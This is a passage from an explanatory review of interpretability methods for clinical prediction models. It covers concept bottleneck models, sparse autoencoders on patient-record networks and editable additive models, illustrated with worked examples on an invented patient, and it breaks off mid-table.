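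Mincu and colleagues also ranked individual inputs with two attribution methods. The two lists of 15 inputs shared only creatinine and blood urea nitrogen. A warming blanket was at the top of one list, and a vitamin for kidney patients was at the top of the other. A concept such as "infection" is easier to discuss with a doctor than either list, but someone has to choose the examples that define it. They acknowledge that users might keep adjusting the examples until the concept they expect appears.

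The scores can also be unstable. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that different random comparison examples give different scores for the same network and concept. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that different layers can give contradictory scores even when a classifier finds the concept in each layer with over 93% accuracy.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has named concepts built into it. One part of the network, g, computes a score for each concept from the record, and a second part, f, predicts the outcome from those scores alone. Training can fit both parts together by minimising

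loss = L(f(g(x)), y) + λ × Σ L(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

x is the record, y is the outcome, cⱼ is the true label for concept j, and each L measures an error. A larger λ makes the concept scores follow their labels more closely, while a smaller λ gives more weight to predicting the outcome.

Suppose such a model, with invented concepts and weights, uses the invented patient's coded data but not the nurse's note. A doctor finds the patient drowsy at noon on Wednesday and changes the model's score for reduced consciousness from 0.1 to 1.

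| Concept | Score | Weight | Product | Product after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Serious infection | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Reduced consciousness | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Constant | | | −3.90 | −3.90 |
| Sum | | | −1.85 | −0.95 |
| Risk | | | 13.6% | 27.9% |

If tests then rule out an infection, the doctor can set that score to 0, and the predicted risk falls to 11.9%. Attribution scores describe a prediction but don't give the doctor a way to change it.

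Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether correcting a model's concept predictions would fix its diagnoses in 1,953 intensive-care patients. The model identifies acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung failure that doctors often fail to record. It predicts 14 concepts, mostly scores for failing organs, before making a diagnosis. It missed 77 cases and raised 46 false alarms. Replacing its predicted concept scores with the true values fixed 24 of the missed cases and 40 of the false alarms.

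However, replacing them with the average of the training patients fixed 26 and 40, so many of the fixes did not depend on accurate information about the patient. The experiment also changed only wrong predictions, and a doctor cannot tell in advance which predictions are wrong.

Narain and colleagues tried correcting one concept and also adjusting related concepts in proportion to their correlation with it. This fixed 38 missed cases and 42 false alarms. In the invented patient, a correlation of 0.3 between drowsiness and infection would raise the infection score from 0.7 to 0.97 and the risk to 36.7%. Those increases would be wrong if the doctor knew that the drowsiness had another cause.

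Basu and colleagues measured both the benefit and the harm of correcting concepts in Steerling-8B, a language model with 33,732 medical concepts in its bottleneck. Changing 20 relevant concepts per case fixed 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections. Changing random concepts fixed 26 and spoiled 29. Software chose the concepts and their new values, so a doctor's corrections might work better, but the result shows that changing a concept with the right name does not always have the intended effect.

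### Labels, lost accuracy and smuggled information

Each training patient needs a label for every concept. A rule can calculate an organ score from test results, but concepts in notes are harder to label. *ShifaMind* (2026), a model that assigns diagnosis codes, gets its concept labels from software that detects negated terms in the text. These labels take little work to produce but are imperfect.

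A short list of concepts may also leave out information that the outcome depends on. According to *ShifaMind*, designers can widen the bottleneck by giving each concept a list of numbers, but this makes the concept harder to inspect. A bottleneck does not always reduce accuracy, however, as Narain and colleagues' basic version performed about as well as their models without one.

Concept scores can also smuggle in information that has nothing to do with the concept. Researchers call this leakage, though it differs from the leakage of future information into a model's inputs. Suppose 100 patients all have an infection and half of them will die. The network gives a score of 0.9 to those who will die and 0.8 to those who will survive. Every score rounds to a correct "yes", yet the second part of the network can predict death perfectly from the difference. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control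 in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures the smuggled information as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the outcome y, c is the true concept and ĉ is its score. Here the true concept leaves the outcome as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit, and the score leaves no uncertainty. The smuggled information is therefore 1 bit.

Correcting a concept score is dangerous when the network has also used that score to encode the outcome. Suppose a doctor confirms an infection by changing its score from 0.8 to 1 in a patient who will survive. The predicted risk of death jumps, because the second part of the network has learned that higher scores mean death. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) shows that scores can carry this extra information, using artificial data in which the concepts reveal nothing about the outcome.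 Models with graded scores were still highly accurate, but accuracy fell to chance, about 0.5, when the scores were limited to yes or no.

A network can score concepts accurately and still pass other information about the outcome through those scores. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) suggests testing for this by training one classifier to predict the outcome from the true concept labels and another to predict it from the network's scores. If the second predicts better, the scores contain information beyond the concept labels.

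Narain and colleagues' second model shows how hard this is to judge. Llama 3, a language model, answered yes-or-no questions about each patient's notes, such as whether the patient had pneumonia, and the answers were added to the bottleneck. Most measures improved by 10% to 20%. Narain and colleagues argued that smuggling had fallen because the mutual information between predicted and true diagnoses had nearly tripled, but mutual information rises with accuracy whatever causes the improvement. One of the questions was whether the discharge summary suggested ARDS, and the expert who assigned the true diagnoses had also read the patients' notes.

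### Concepts proposed by a language model

In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose the concepts as well. It suggested yes-or-no questions, answered them from the notes, and kept the ones that most improved a logistic regression. Clinicians and data scientists then reviewed the resulting model and changed the language model's instructions. Each review took one or two hours.

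Their first task was to predict which children with a head injury would be diagnosed with a brain injury. The first round reached an AUROC of 0.92, partly by relying on unsuitable concepts. One was whether the note mentioned a standard coma scale, which reflects how staff write notes. Another was "brain bleed", which doctors usually learn about from a scan, and many of the children had come from other hospitals with the diagnosis already made. After the team removed children who already had scan results and reworded the questions, the AUROC was 0.90. Further rounds raised it to 0.91, compared with 0.75 for a widely used rule applied to the same notes.

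Yes-or-no answers can't carry extra information through small differences in scores, and the team could spot the bad concepts by reading them. But one of their changes is risky. After seeing that a normal coma score raised the predicted risk, they required each weight to have the direction that the language model predicted. The pneumonia researchers discovered their asthma problem because a rule had the wrong direction. A requirement like this could hide such a problem without removing its cause.

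### Concepts nobody thought of

All these methods depend on someone thinking of the concept. In Feng and colleagues' second task, predicting kidney injury after surgery, the first round's instructions mentioned only patient characteristics, and the AUROC was 0.60. The team noted that the type of operation often matters more, and the next round, with new instructions, reached 0.70.

Low accuracy gave that team a reason to look for something missing. Results from probes and concept vectors don't show whether an important concept has been left out. If a network's prediction for the invented patient depended mainly on how often nurses took measurements, probes for kidney injury and infection could both succeed without revealing that dependence. Mincu and colleagues wrote that it would be desirable to know how much of the signal a set of concepts covers.

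Some methods, including sparse autoencoders, look for concepts without labels. Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, found four of five predefined concepts in health records this way. Their method offers an expert several explanations of the data, and the expert chooses the one that best fits their expectations. This makes the concepts easier to accept, but the expert may pass over a pattern that nobody expected.

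## What do sparse autoencoders find inside models of patient records?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets researchers look for concepts in a network without choosing them in advance. It is a second, much simpler network trained on the hidden states of a finished model. It rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and people or software then try to interpret each feature. Researchers developed the method mainly on language models, and the first systematic studies of models of coded patient records appeared in 2026.

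### How a sparse autoencoder works

Deep Patient's first autoencoder squeezed 41,072 inputs into 500 numbers. An SAE does the reverse. It turns a short list of numbers into a much longer one, but almost every entry in the longer list is zero. The version that Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, used has this form:

z = TopK(W₁ × h + b₁, K)

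ĥ = W₂ × z + b₂

error = Σ (h − ĥ)²

Here h is the hidden state, a list of 384 numbers. The table of weights W₁ turns it into 3,072 scores, one for each feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the K = 16 highest scores and sets the other 3,056 to zero. Each feature has a direction, a column of 384 numbers in W₂. The SAE multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction and adds up the results to get ĥ, the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the reconstruction error, without using any diagnoses, outcomes or clinical labels.

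The invented patient's hidden state is (1, 2). Suppose an SAE has four features, K is 1, and the constants are zero. Each feature's score is then found by multiplying the hidden state by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results.

| Feature | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2.0 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| D | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0 |

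The reconstruction is 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76), and the squared error is 0.32² + 0.24² = 0.16. If the final regression used the reconstruction instead of the real hidden state, the predicted risk would rise from 13.6% to 14.4%.

Feature C has the same direction as the infection vector in the earlier example of concept activation vectors. To find that vector, someone had to collect records of patients with infections. An SAE finds its directions without such examples, but someone has to name each one afterwards, usually by looking at the records in which the feature is most active.

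A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have more features than the hidden state has coordinates because only a few features are active at once. This suits networks that have to represent more medical facts than they have coordinates. Like probes, SAEs avoid the rotation problem that makes single coordinates hard to name, because their directions can rotate along with the hidden states.

A smaller K makes a patient easier to describe, with 16 active features rather than 128, for example, but it makes the reconstruction worse. On one dataset, Sainsbury and colleagues' reconstructions captured 67% of the variance in the hidden states with 8 active features, 85% with 16 and 94% with 32. Making the dictionary four times larger, from 1,536 features to 6,144, added only about one percentage point. Another common design, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own learned threshold and sets any score below it to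 zero, so the number of active features varies between events.

### From single codes to groups of thirty

Sainsbury and colleagues studied FlatASCEND, a transformer with 14.5 million parameters that predicts the next event in a patient's record. Each event is one token, such as "troponin, top fifth". They trained a separate SAE at each of ten depths in the network. The table uses outpatient records to compare the SAE at the shallowest depth with the one at layer 6, where the hidden states were hardest to reconstruct.

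| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features that respond to a single token | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of different tokens per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features confined to one category, such as drugs or laboratory tests | 85.3% | 4.4% |

At layer 0, the network has not yet combined the tokens, so SAE features can do little more than identify individual tokens. By layer 6, the features describe combinations. Sainsbury and colleagues describe one that is most active on high levels of troponin, a marker of heart damage, and also on high white cell counts and electrolyte replacement. It predicted death better than any other single feature at that layer. Another is active on benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, a combination typical of sedated patients on a ventilator.

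These examples are easy to interpret, partly because Sainsbury and colleagues chose features whose activity was concentrated in one category. The average feature is harder to interpret. The outpatient data have only 220 different tokens, so a feature that responds to 30 of them covers about one in seven. At layer 6, 92% of the features drew more than half of their activity from one category, but a category such as laboratory tests is much broader than a clinical concept. The sedation feature also shows that SAEs find care-process signals as readily as physiology. It represents what staff gave the patient, so any underlying illness has to be inferred.

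### What the diagnosis alone would predict

A feature can seem to capture a particular kind of patient when it only detects a diagnosis. Suppose a feature is active on reflux diagnoses, and the patients are often middle-aged and often have gastritis. It may respond to that kind of patient, or only to reflux, since people with reflux tend to be middle-aged and have gastritis anyway.

In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) built a test for this into their catalogue of features. They trained a small transformer on 5.1 million diagnoses from 502,383 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. The records included only the first occurrence of each disease and its date. Like BEHRT, the model was trained to fill in hidden events. SAEs on its two layers then produced 7,712 features that were active at least once.

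For each feature, Antal and colleagues computed what its diagnoses alone would predict:

expected share of a context = Σ over diagnoses (diagnosis's share of the feature's activity × how often the context accompanies that diagnosis)

For example, suppose 60% of a feature's activity falls on reflux and 40% on asthma. If gastritis is on record for 31% of reflux events and 10% of asthma events, it should be on record for 0.6 × 31 + 0.4 × 10 = 22.6% of the feature's activity. If the observed share is about 23%, the feature adds no information beyond the diagnoses. If it is 80%, the feature is active mainly in a subgroup, the events with gastritis on record.

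One feature picked out people with reflux who also had gastritis or duodenitis on record. Reflux accounted for 98.6% of its activity, and 99.6% of that activity came from people with at least one of the other two conditions, compared with an expected 31.2%. The rule "the diagnosis is reflux and the patient has gastritis or duodenitis" matched the feature's activity almost perfectly on held-out patients.

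Antal and colleagues then edited records to check the interpretation. When they inserted an earlier gastritis diagnosis into 128 records where the feature was inactive, it became active in 98.4% of them. They also tested deletion on 128 records, but only 42 of those had an earlier gastritis diagnosis to delete, and the other 86 went through unchanged. The feature stayed active in 68% of the 128, which implies that the deletion switched it off in 41 of the 42.

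Other features depend on age or season. One responds to appendicitis in people under about 30, and it switched off in all 51 records where the researchers moved the event to age 60. Another responds to asthma, especially when the date is in April or May. This could reflect pollen or the timing of appointments, and the feature alone isn't enough to tell which.

The most useful discovery may be a feature whose activity was concentrated on July 1 and came almost entirely from diagnoses that participants had reported themselves. Antal and colleagues attribute this to imputed dates, which are filled in when the real ones are missing. Moving those events to June 15 switched the feature off, and moving other events to July 1 switched it on in 90.6% of cases. Someone who studied only the network's predictions might have mistaken this quirk of data entry for a seasonal pattern in disease.

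### Features built to be readable

Yeo and colleagues tried to make features readable by building constraints into the autoencoder. Their method, TI-SAE (Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder), works on networks that predict death, readmission or a long stay from the first 48 hours in intensive care. It arranges a network's hidden states in a grid, with a row for each hour and a column for each of about 135 clinical variables. Each of the 1,280 features can use only three variables in its reconstruction and is active in at most four time windows, or "islands". A training penalty also encourages each feature to draw on variables from a single organ system.

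The results look much more like clinical concepts than a list of 30 tokens does. One feature combines creatinine, blood urea nitrogen and urine output, and is labeled "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (oliguria means low urine output). Patients in whom it was active had about five times the odds of dying. The feature would fit the invented patient if the urine output was in the coded data and not only in the nurse's note.

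Even when a feature is limited to three variables, they may not belong together. A feature for severe acidosis also includes a type of insulin. Yeo and colleagues suggest that diabetic patients may explain this, but they do not know whether the link is real or a peculiarity of the training data. In another feature, a marker of heart strain carried weight even in example patients who had never been tested for it.

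A language model wrote the labels from each feature's main variables, its link with death and up to ten example patients. Four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years' experience, then rated 30 of the labels from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). Their average ratings were 4.07, 4.17, 4.20 and 4.40.

These ratings are good, but they show only that the labels fitted the examples. The clinicians saw the same evidence as the language model and rated no labels from a simpler method for comparison. Pairs of clinicians also agreed only moderately, with weighted kappas between 0.11 and 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Six of the 30 labels got a 1 or 2 from at least one clinician. A typical complaint was that a label such as "Cardiogenic Shock" named a specific cause when the three variables could not distinguish between kinds of shock.

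Yeo and colleagues also tested whether the features make better explanations for individual patients. A language model wrote one explanation from the labelled features and another from the inputs with the highest attribution scores, and a second language model chose between them. When the scores came from integrated gradients, the second model preferred the explanation from labelled features 33 times to 15 for reasoning in clinical concepts and 32 to 18 for usefulness in practice. The two explanations were nearly tied on faithfulness. The majority votes of the four clinicians showed the same pattern.

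When Yeo and colleagues removed the labels, explanations from the features lost most of this advantage and no longer clearly beat those from individual inputs. The readers had mostly preferred the language model's wording. Yeo and colleagues reply that the labels rest on evidence from many patients, which only a shared dictionary can supply. This is a fair defence of the labels as summaries, but the SAE's contribution then depends on how accurately the language model names its features.

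Antal and colleagues had too many features for clinicians to rate. For the 7,167 with enough activity, software searched for a short rule that predicted when each one was active, and a language model wrote a description without seeing the rule. The language model rated only 211 of its descriptions as highly specific and well supported, and 2,972 as plausible but uncertain. The typical rule predicted activity almost perfectly in the first group (median score 1.00) and much less well in the second (0.56), on a scale where 0 is chance. These results help researchers decide which descriptions to check first, but no clinician has checked them yet.

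### Would a second dictionary have the same features?

SAE training also starts from random numbers, so several teams trained their SAEs more than once on the same network and counted how many features reappeared.

| Study | What counted as the same feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sainsbury and colleagues | Directions with a cosine similarity above 0.7 across three SAEs | 21% at layer 6, 42% at layer 0 |
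| Antal and colleagues | A combined score for direction, activity, diagnoses and context, across three SAEs | 53% in at least two SAEs, 37% in all three |
| Yeo and colleagues | At least two of the three main variables in common, after pairing the most similar features | 77% of pairs |

The percentages are not comparable, because each team defined a match differently. Antal and colleagues' 53% is also a share of feature instances, so a recurring feature is counted once for each SAE that contains it. For example, if three SAEs produce ten distinct features, with three appearing in every SAE and seven appearing in only one each, there are 16 instances. Nine of those instances (56%) recur, but only 3 of the 10 distinct features do. When each distinct feature is counted once, Antal and colleagues' own figure is 30%.

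Simple features recur across SAEs more often than features that depend on context, so the features most interesting to a clinician are often the least reliable. In *TRAIL-UKB*, 77% of the instances that detect a single diagnosis had a counterpart in another SAE, and context-dependent features mostly had lower rates. The five features that Antal and colleagues chose as illustrations, including those for reflux with gastritis and for July 1, appeared in all three SAEs. Sainsbury and colleagues found a similar decline with depth.

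TI-SAE's high figure is partly due to its design, since features limited to three variables have fewer ways to differ. Even within matched pairs, the strengths of the two features across patients correlated at only 0.41. Two SAEs can both have a feature for creatinine and urine output, but those features can be strong in different patients.

Duan and Qiu (2026), in *ECG-InterpBench*, help explain why features vary so much. They trained 450 SAEs on six networks that analyse electrocardiograms. On 100,000 recordings from the Boston hospital, matched features from different training runs had an average similarity of only 0.29 to 0.38. But the most active features of each SAE together spanned much the same part of the hidden state, with an overlap of 0.70 to 0.78, where 1 would be identical. The SAEs seem to capture similar information but divide it differently among their features.

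Using a single feature as a clinical measurement is risky. If a hospital retrained its sparse autoencoder, a feature that doctors relied on might disappear even though the network itself had not changed. Sainsbury and colleagues advise treating individual features as illustrations, not as robust biomarkers.

### What the translation loses

An SAE never reconstructs the hidden state perfectly, so a model that uses the SAE's features may predict less well than one that uses the full hidden state. Sainsbury and colleagues tested this by training one logistic regression on the features and another on the hidden state to predict death.

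| Data used for the prediction | SAE features | Full hidden state | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU-CRD, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| Outpatients, first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| MIMIC-IV, whole stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |

The numbers are AUROCs, and eICU-CRD is a public database of intensive-care stays at 208 hospitals. On MIMIC-IV at 48 hours, the SAE features did worse than token counts, so converting the hidden state into features lost useful information. The loss was much smaller on eICU-CRD, where the confidence intervals for the features and the hidden state overlap. The outpatient row is based on only 41 deaths.

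The last row is a case of leakage, because the whole stay includes events just before death, such as comfort-care orders. It is also the only row in which the SAE features perform best, likely because a regression can very easily use these events when a feature is active only on them. Testing SAEs only on complete records would therefore make them appear to improve predictions.

The features were especially poor at predicting length of stay. On the outpatient data, they explained 13% of its variation, compared with 67% for the hidden state. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that keeping only the strongest features preserves distinct events but discards the many small values that carry information about amounts. However, allowing 128 active features instead of 16 made the prediction worse than always guessing the average, which looks more like a regression overfitting to too many inputs.

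Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee useful features. In tests by Duan and Qiu, the network whose hidden states were easiest to reconstruct ranked fifth of six on how closely single features matched clinical measurements such as heart rate.

Antal and colleagues' SAEs captured more than 99.7% of the variance in their much smaller network. They tested the features on treatment-resistant depression, which they defined as at least two switches between adequate courses of antidepressants. Of 14,905 eligible people, 968 met this definition. The table gives results for the 2,980 people in the test set, 184 of whom met it.

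| Inputs | AUROC (95% interval) | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses and demographics | 0.551 (0.507 to 0.595) | 0.081 |
| Hand-built summaries of the history | 0.625 (0.585 to 0.666) | 0.111 |
| SAE features | 0.643 (0.605 to 0.682) | 0.124 |
| Hidden state | 0.655 (0.615 to 0.695) | 0.127 |
| Fine-tuned network | 0.678 (0.640 to 0.717) | 0.135 |

The intervals for the SAE features and the hand-built summaries overlap heavily. In a direct comparison on the same patients, the difference in AUROC could be anywhere from −0.004 to +0.042, so it is unclear which did better. Only the hidden state and the fine-tuned network were clearly better than the hand-built summaries on AUROC, and no model was clearly better on AUPRC. The models also used diagnoses from after the switches, so these numbers don't measure how well anyone could predict resistance in advance.

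The SAE did make the score easier to examine. Antal and colleagues fitted a regression to the reconstructed hidden states, then rewrote the regression as a weighted sum of features, which is possible because the reconstruction is itself a weighted sum. In the small example, the regression weights are 0.5 and 0.4, so feature C has a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62 and adds 2.2 × 0.62 = 1.36 to the sum.

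For depression, the ten features selected as stable and influential included anxiety, back pain and obesity, which a psychiatrist might expect. The ten also included one feature for diagnoses dated 1997 to 2005 and one for entries recorded in primary care. Seven of the ten had a counterpart in at least one other sparse autoencoder.

### Do the features drive the predictions?

An accurately named feature might still have no effect on the network's output. Researchers test this by changing the feature's value and measuring how the prediction changes.

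To remove a feature, Sainsbury and colleagues subtract only its contribution from the hidden state. Setting the feature to zero and replacing the hidden state with the new reconstruction would also introduce the reconstruction error. In their experiments, subtraction reduced the noise about 86-fold. Removing feature C from the invented patient this way gives (1, 2) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24), and the predicted risk falls from 13.6% to 3.9%.

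The drug warfarin slows blood clotting and so raises a test result called INR. FlatASCEND reproduces this link in the records it simulates. Sainsbury and colleagues tested whether its features for high INR carry the link. If they do, removing them should weaken it. The team ran four versions of the experiment and compared each with removing random features. In three, removing the INR features had a larger effect than removing random ones did on average, but in one of those three the link became stronger. In all four, the effect fell within the range that removing random features produced.

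Antal and colleagues instead added features. They hid a diagnosis in 128 records and pushed the hidden state along a feature's direction. This raised the network's score for the matching diagnosis in tests of reflux, asthma and appendicitis. It also raised that score in people whose hidden diagnosis was something else and who had no record of the disease. The direction for reflux with gastritis therefore seems to act on the rest of the network as something like a signal for "more reflux", whatever the context.

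The evidence is stronger for TI-SAE. Yeo and colleagues trained a second small network to choose 64 feature windows per patient that reproduce the original prediction. Removing the 26 highest-ranked features changed the predicted risk by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for removing features in random order.

TI-SAE is also the SAE method that had the best deletion scores (AOPC) on four of five networks in the earlier comparison. On a transformer that reads binned values, for example, it scored 0.086, against 0.063 for the best competing method. However, that ranking comes from the nearest-value test, which Yeo and colleagues prefer. When they deleted the events outright, TI-SAE led on only two of the five networks, and when they substituted the median value, it led on one, by 0.099 to 0.098.

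The scores depended heavily on the selector. Without it, ranking the feature windows by how active they were gave 0.037 on the same transformer, worse than integrated gradients at 0.060. The selector also did poorly without the dictionary, when the researchers applied it directly to the hidden states. Among the parts of the design that make features readable, the limit of three variables per feature mattered most for these scores. Without it, the score for predicting death fell from 0.149 to 0.061, and each feature drew on 22 to 37 variables. Removing the time windows hardly changed the score (0.145), and removing the penalty that groups variables by organ system raised it to 0.184.

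### Searching for new signs of disease

SAE features could also help researchers find signs of disease that nobody has described. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, looked for such signs in patients who had an abdominal CT scan. They trained an SAE on each of three existing networks, one each for the scans, the radiologists' reports and the laboratory results. The SAEs produced 4,285 features from 14,652 patients.

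Holland and colleagues paired every feature with 141 diseases that might appear one to four years after the scan. Testing 604,185 pairs at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 would produce thousands of links by chance, so they divided the threshold by the number of pairs to get about 8 in 100 million. This left 4,463 links involving 397 features. One feature from the radiology reports, which they interpret as cirrhosis with swollen veins, predicted later liver cancer in all four patient groups. Doctors have long known about that link, so finding it is some evidence that the method detects real associations.

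Holland and colleagues found 69.3% of the links again in other patients from the same site and 74.3% at a second site. At a third site, in another state, 54.7% of the links from scans and reports held up. Unlike in the retraining studies, the researchers froze the SAEs and applied the same features everywhere, so the result shows that the links are real, but not that a newly trained SAE would find the same features.

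The team also compared the features from *Glyph* with published markers. An AI agent went through 342,647 papers and reconstructed 411 of these markers in the same data. For each disease, the team took the ten best features and the ten best published markers. In new patients, 64.8% of the features' links to diseases held up, compared with 41.2% of the published markers' links. The comparison probably favors the features, because the team had chosen the 141 diseases that were easiest to predict from the networks' hidden states.

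Nearly half of the high-risk features from the scans described something that the accompanying reports did not consistently mention. These could be early signs of disease that radiologists overlook, or things they see but don't consider worth writing down. The features also include tubes, drains and traces of surgery, which predict illness because sick patients have them. *Glyph* names the features automatically, so a radiologist would have to look at the scans behind each one to tell a new sign of disease from a drain.

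## Can a readable model do as well?

Probes, attribution scores and sparse autoencoders are used to interpret a network after it has been trained. The alternative is to use only models that a person can read from the start. With a table of well-chosen variables, these models are usually almost as accurate as a network, and sometimes just as accurate. The gap can be larger with written notes and long histories, although language models can now turn some of that material into readable features.

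### The case for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for this alternative. Rudin calls a model interpretable if limits on its form make it useful to people or consistent with what they know. For example, a model might be built so that predicted risk never falls as age increases. For tabular data, a short model is often best, since people can keep only about seven items in mind at once.

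Rudin's main objection to explaining a black box is that the explanation can't match it perfectly. If it did, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which patients those are.

Even an explanation that always agrees with the model may be wrong about the reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that race helped to explain them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, and that race may have helped to explain the scores only because it is correlated with age and criminal history. With a readable model, anyone could check whether race was used.

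Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. In a project on power failures in New York, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions considerably. Neither example is medical, but John and colleagues' logistic regression also performed about as well as deep networks on a table of diagnoses and drugs.

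The usual reply is that notes, images and long sequences are different. A pixel or a single word means little on its own, so a person or a network has to build meaningful features first. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains for images, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy. It is less clear whether coded health records belong with these kinds of data. Counts of grouped codes beat a pretrained network on most of Gao and colleagues' tasks. Curiosity's simulations predicted readmission better than counts did, but those counts were a weak baseline.

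### One curve for each variable

Logistic regression is easy to read, but it assumes that each extra unit of a variable adds the same amount to the sum. Generalised additive models drop that assumption. They give each variable its own curve and add up the heights of the curves. The version that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia also has terms for pairs of variables:

sum = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

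Here β₀ is a constant, fⱼ is the curve for variable j, and fᵢⱼ is a surface for the pair of variables i and j, which a doctor can view as a heat map. The model converts the sum into a risk in the same way as logistic regression, which is the special case where every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

The software first builds the curves from many small decision trees, each using one variable. It then ranks all pairs of variables by how much they would reduce the remaining errors and adds the best few. The pneumonia model had 46 single-variable curves and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Its age curve ran from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those 85 and over. The difference of 0.60 means that the odds of death were about 1.8 times (e^0.60) as high for the older group.

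Suppose an additive model with invented curves predicts the invented patient's risk of death. The creatinine curve has a height of 0.60 at 1.7 mg/dL, dips to 0.40 at 1.9 and climbs to 0.80 at 2.1. Kidney disease does not explain such a dip, which could be due to chance or to early treatment of a few patients. A doctor can replace the dip with a straight line between the neighbouring points, which raises the curve to 0.70 at 1.9.

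| Term | Patient's value | Height before the edit | Height after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.9 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Slope (mg/dL per day) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Antibiotic ordered | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Creatinine and slope together | 1.9 and 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Constant | | −3.25 | −3.25 |
| Sum | | −2.15 | −1.85 |
| Risk | | 10.4% | 13.6% |

*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for this kind of edit. In its example, a doctor replaces the learned curve for pneumonia deaths between the ages of 81 and 87 with a gradual rise. The tool updates the model's accuracy as the doctor draws and lists the characteristics of the patients whose predicted risk changes. It also keeps a history of edits, where the doctor can note reasons and undo changes. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes two physicians on the research team who used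 the tool to edit models for sepsis and pneumonia, and a plan to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital. These examples show that doctors can make such edits, but not that the edits make patients safer.

The live accuracy figures can also be misleading. If a doctor redraws the asthma term so that asthma raises the risk, the model will fit the old records worse, because patients with asthma died less often in those records. A correct edit should therefore lower the AUROC, as many bad edits would.

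Editing one curve leaves the others unchanged, so it does not always fully correct the model. The pneumonia data also had variables for wheezing and chronic lung disease, which could capture part of the asthma effect. If they do, the edited model still underestimates the risk of some patients with asthma.

### Accuracy against black boxes

Caruana and colleagues compared the AUROCs of additive models and three other methods on the pneumonia data and on a much larger readmission dataset, with hundreds of thousands of patients and thousands of variables.

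| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost, a form of boosting | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs came first on pneumonia and nearly tied with boosting on readmission. But the pneumonia test set had only 4,352 patients, of whom roughly 470 died, so chance could account for gaps of 0.01. The table also omits neural networks. On the pneumonia data, the networks that the original project rejected had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, and the additive model with pairs beat it by 0.014, so the additive model may have recovered most but not all of the networks' advantage.

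The current form of these models is the explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to that of XGBoost, but as background, not as a clinical test result. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black-box model did better, with an AUROC of 0.917 against 0.900 for an additive model with smooth curves. The paper describes this difference as a real loss of accuracy.

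The same paper also built a predictor from explanations of the black box, with little loss of accuracy. This suggests that a hospital could keep the black box and still learn much of what a readable model would have shown. The result doesn't answer Rudin's point about COMPAS, because a predictor can match a black box's accuracy without using the inputs the same way.

Comparisons also depend on how carefully researchers tune each model. *MedFeat* covers seven clinical tasks, including predicting death, discharge and readmission, with 16 to 41 variables each. The table gives the average AUROC using those variables, first with the software's default settings and then after an automatic search for better settings.

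| Model | Default settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.719 | 0.722 |
| XGBoost | 0.694 | 0.748 |

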